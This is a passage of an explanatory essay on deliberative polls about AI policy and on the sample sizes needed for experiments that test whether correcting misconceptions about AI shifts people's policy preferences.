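Some of these events focused on one kind of AI. In October 2025, Stanford researchers gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss that state's AI law. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI. Participants who arrived thinking of ChatGPT would have had to picture something more like the software a bank uses to assess loans. An earlier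 forum, run with Meta, asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about the future of chatbots, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. A later forum on AI agents has Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as partners, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

Opinions may change at a deliberative event because a misconception was corrected, but there are many other possible causes. Participants also hear arguments for and against each policy, learn about risks they had not considered, and meet people whose lives differ from theirs. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to participants selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments. Two groups given the same briefing could therefore end up with different views because someone in one group made a good case.

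The Colorado deliberation had control groups that did not take part. These can show whether opinions would have changed anyway, for instance because of the news, but not which part of the event changed them. To find that out, organisers would have to randomly assign people to a lesson on how AI systems work, a discussion of the policies, both, or neither. They could then measure the effect of the lesson by comparing people who had only the lesson with people who had neither.

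Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment that assigned over 4,000 Americans to talk with an LLM about either travel or a topic from an earlier deliberative poll. The travel group shows the effect of chatting with an LLM by itself. A study of lessons about how AI works needs a similar control, such as a lesson of the same length about the history of computing, because attention and effort could also affect people's answers.

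One published experiment seems to combine knowledge and deliberation on AI. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) cites it as an article in *AI & Society* on "Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector". The article's title suggests it was about whether public bodies should use AI. A person could support that use and also want strict rules for the companies that supply the AI.

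### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment on correction may well find no difference between its groups, and how much that would mean depends on its size. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect while using a 5% threshold for significance. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The table converts d into more familiar units, taking the standard deviation of 1.63 from Lundgren and Tallberg's question about regulation.

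| Effect (d) | Change in a yes-or-no answer, starting from 50% | Change on the seven-point scale | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.08 | 6,280 |
| 0.1 | 5 percentage points | 0.16 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 10 percentage points | 0.33 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 15 percentage points | 0.49 | 170 |

If a lesson's effect were as large as the gap between Lundgren and Tallberg's more and less knowledgeable respondents, an experiment would need about 630 people in each group to detect it. The 2024 study of machine, tool and companion videos had fewer than 120 per group, enough to detect only effects of about 0.37 standard deviations or larger. Even if the study had measured policy preferences and found no effect, it could have missed a politically important change.

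A deliberative poll with 202 participants and a control group of the same size could detect an effect as small as about 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for 52 people in each group. Surveying the same people before and after roughly halves the number of participants needed if their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7 and the analysis adjusts for the earlier ones. Discussion raises the number needed because it makes members of a group more alike. With discussion groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, 202 participants provide about as much information as 140 separate people.

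The range of effects consistent with an experiment's result is more informative than whether the result was significant. In standard deviations, that range is approximately the observed difference plus or minus 1.96√(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. With 390 people per group and no observed difference, it runs from −0.14 to 0.14. A large effect is then very unlikely, but if support for a policy is near 50%, a change of seven percentage points is still possible. With 1,570 per group, the limit is about 3.5 points, which could still decide a close referendum.

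Correcting a mistaken belief can only help people who hold it, such as the third of Searchlight respondents who thought that chatbots write by following rules set by programmers. If the correction changed those people's preferences by 0.3 standard deviations and nobody else's, the average effect would be 0.1, and researchers would need 1,570 people in each group to detect this. If they first screened for people with that belief, 170 in each group would be enough.

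Even a very large experiment could miss changes that cancel out. An explanation of fine-tuning might increase support for stricter chatbot laws among people who had expected an easy technical fix, and reduce it among people who had thought developers had no influence over chatbots. If the two groups were the same size and their views shifted equally, average support would stay the same. Researchers could detect these changes only by recording what each person believed before the explanation and analysing the two groups separately.
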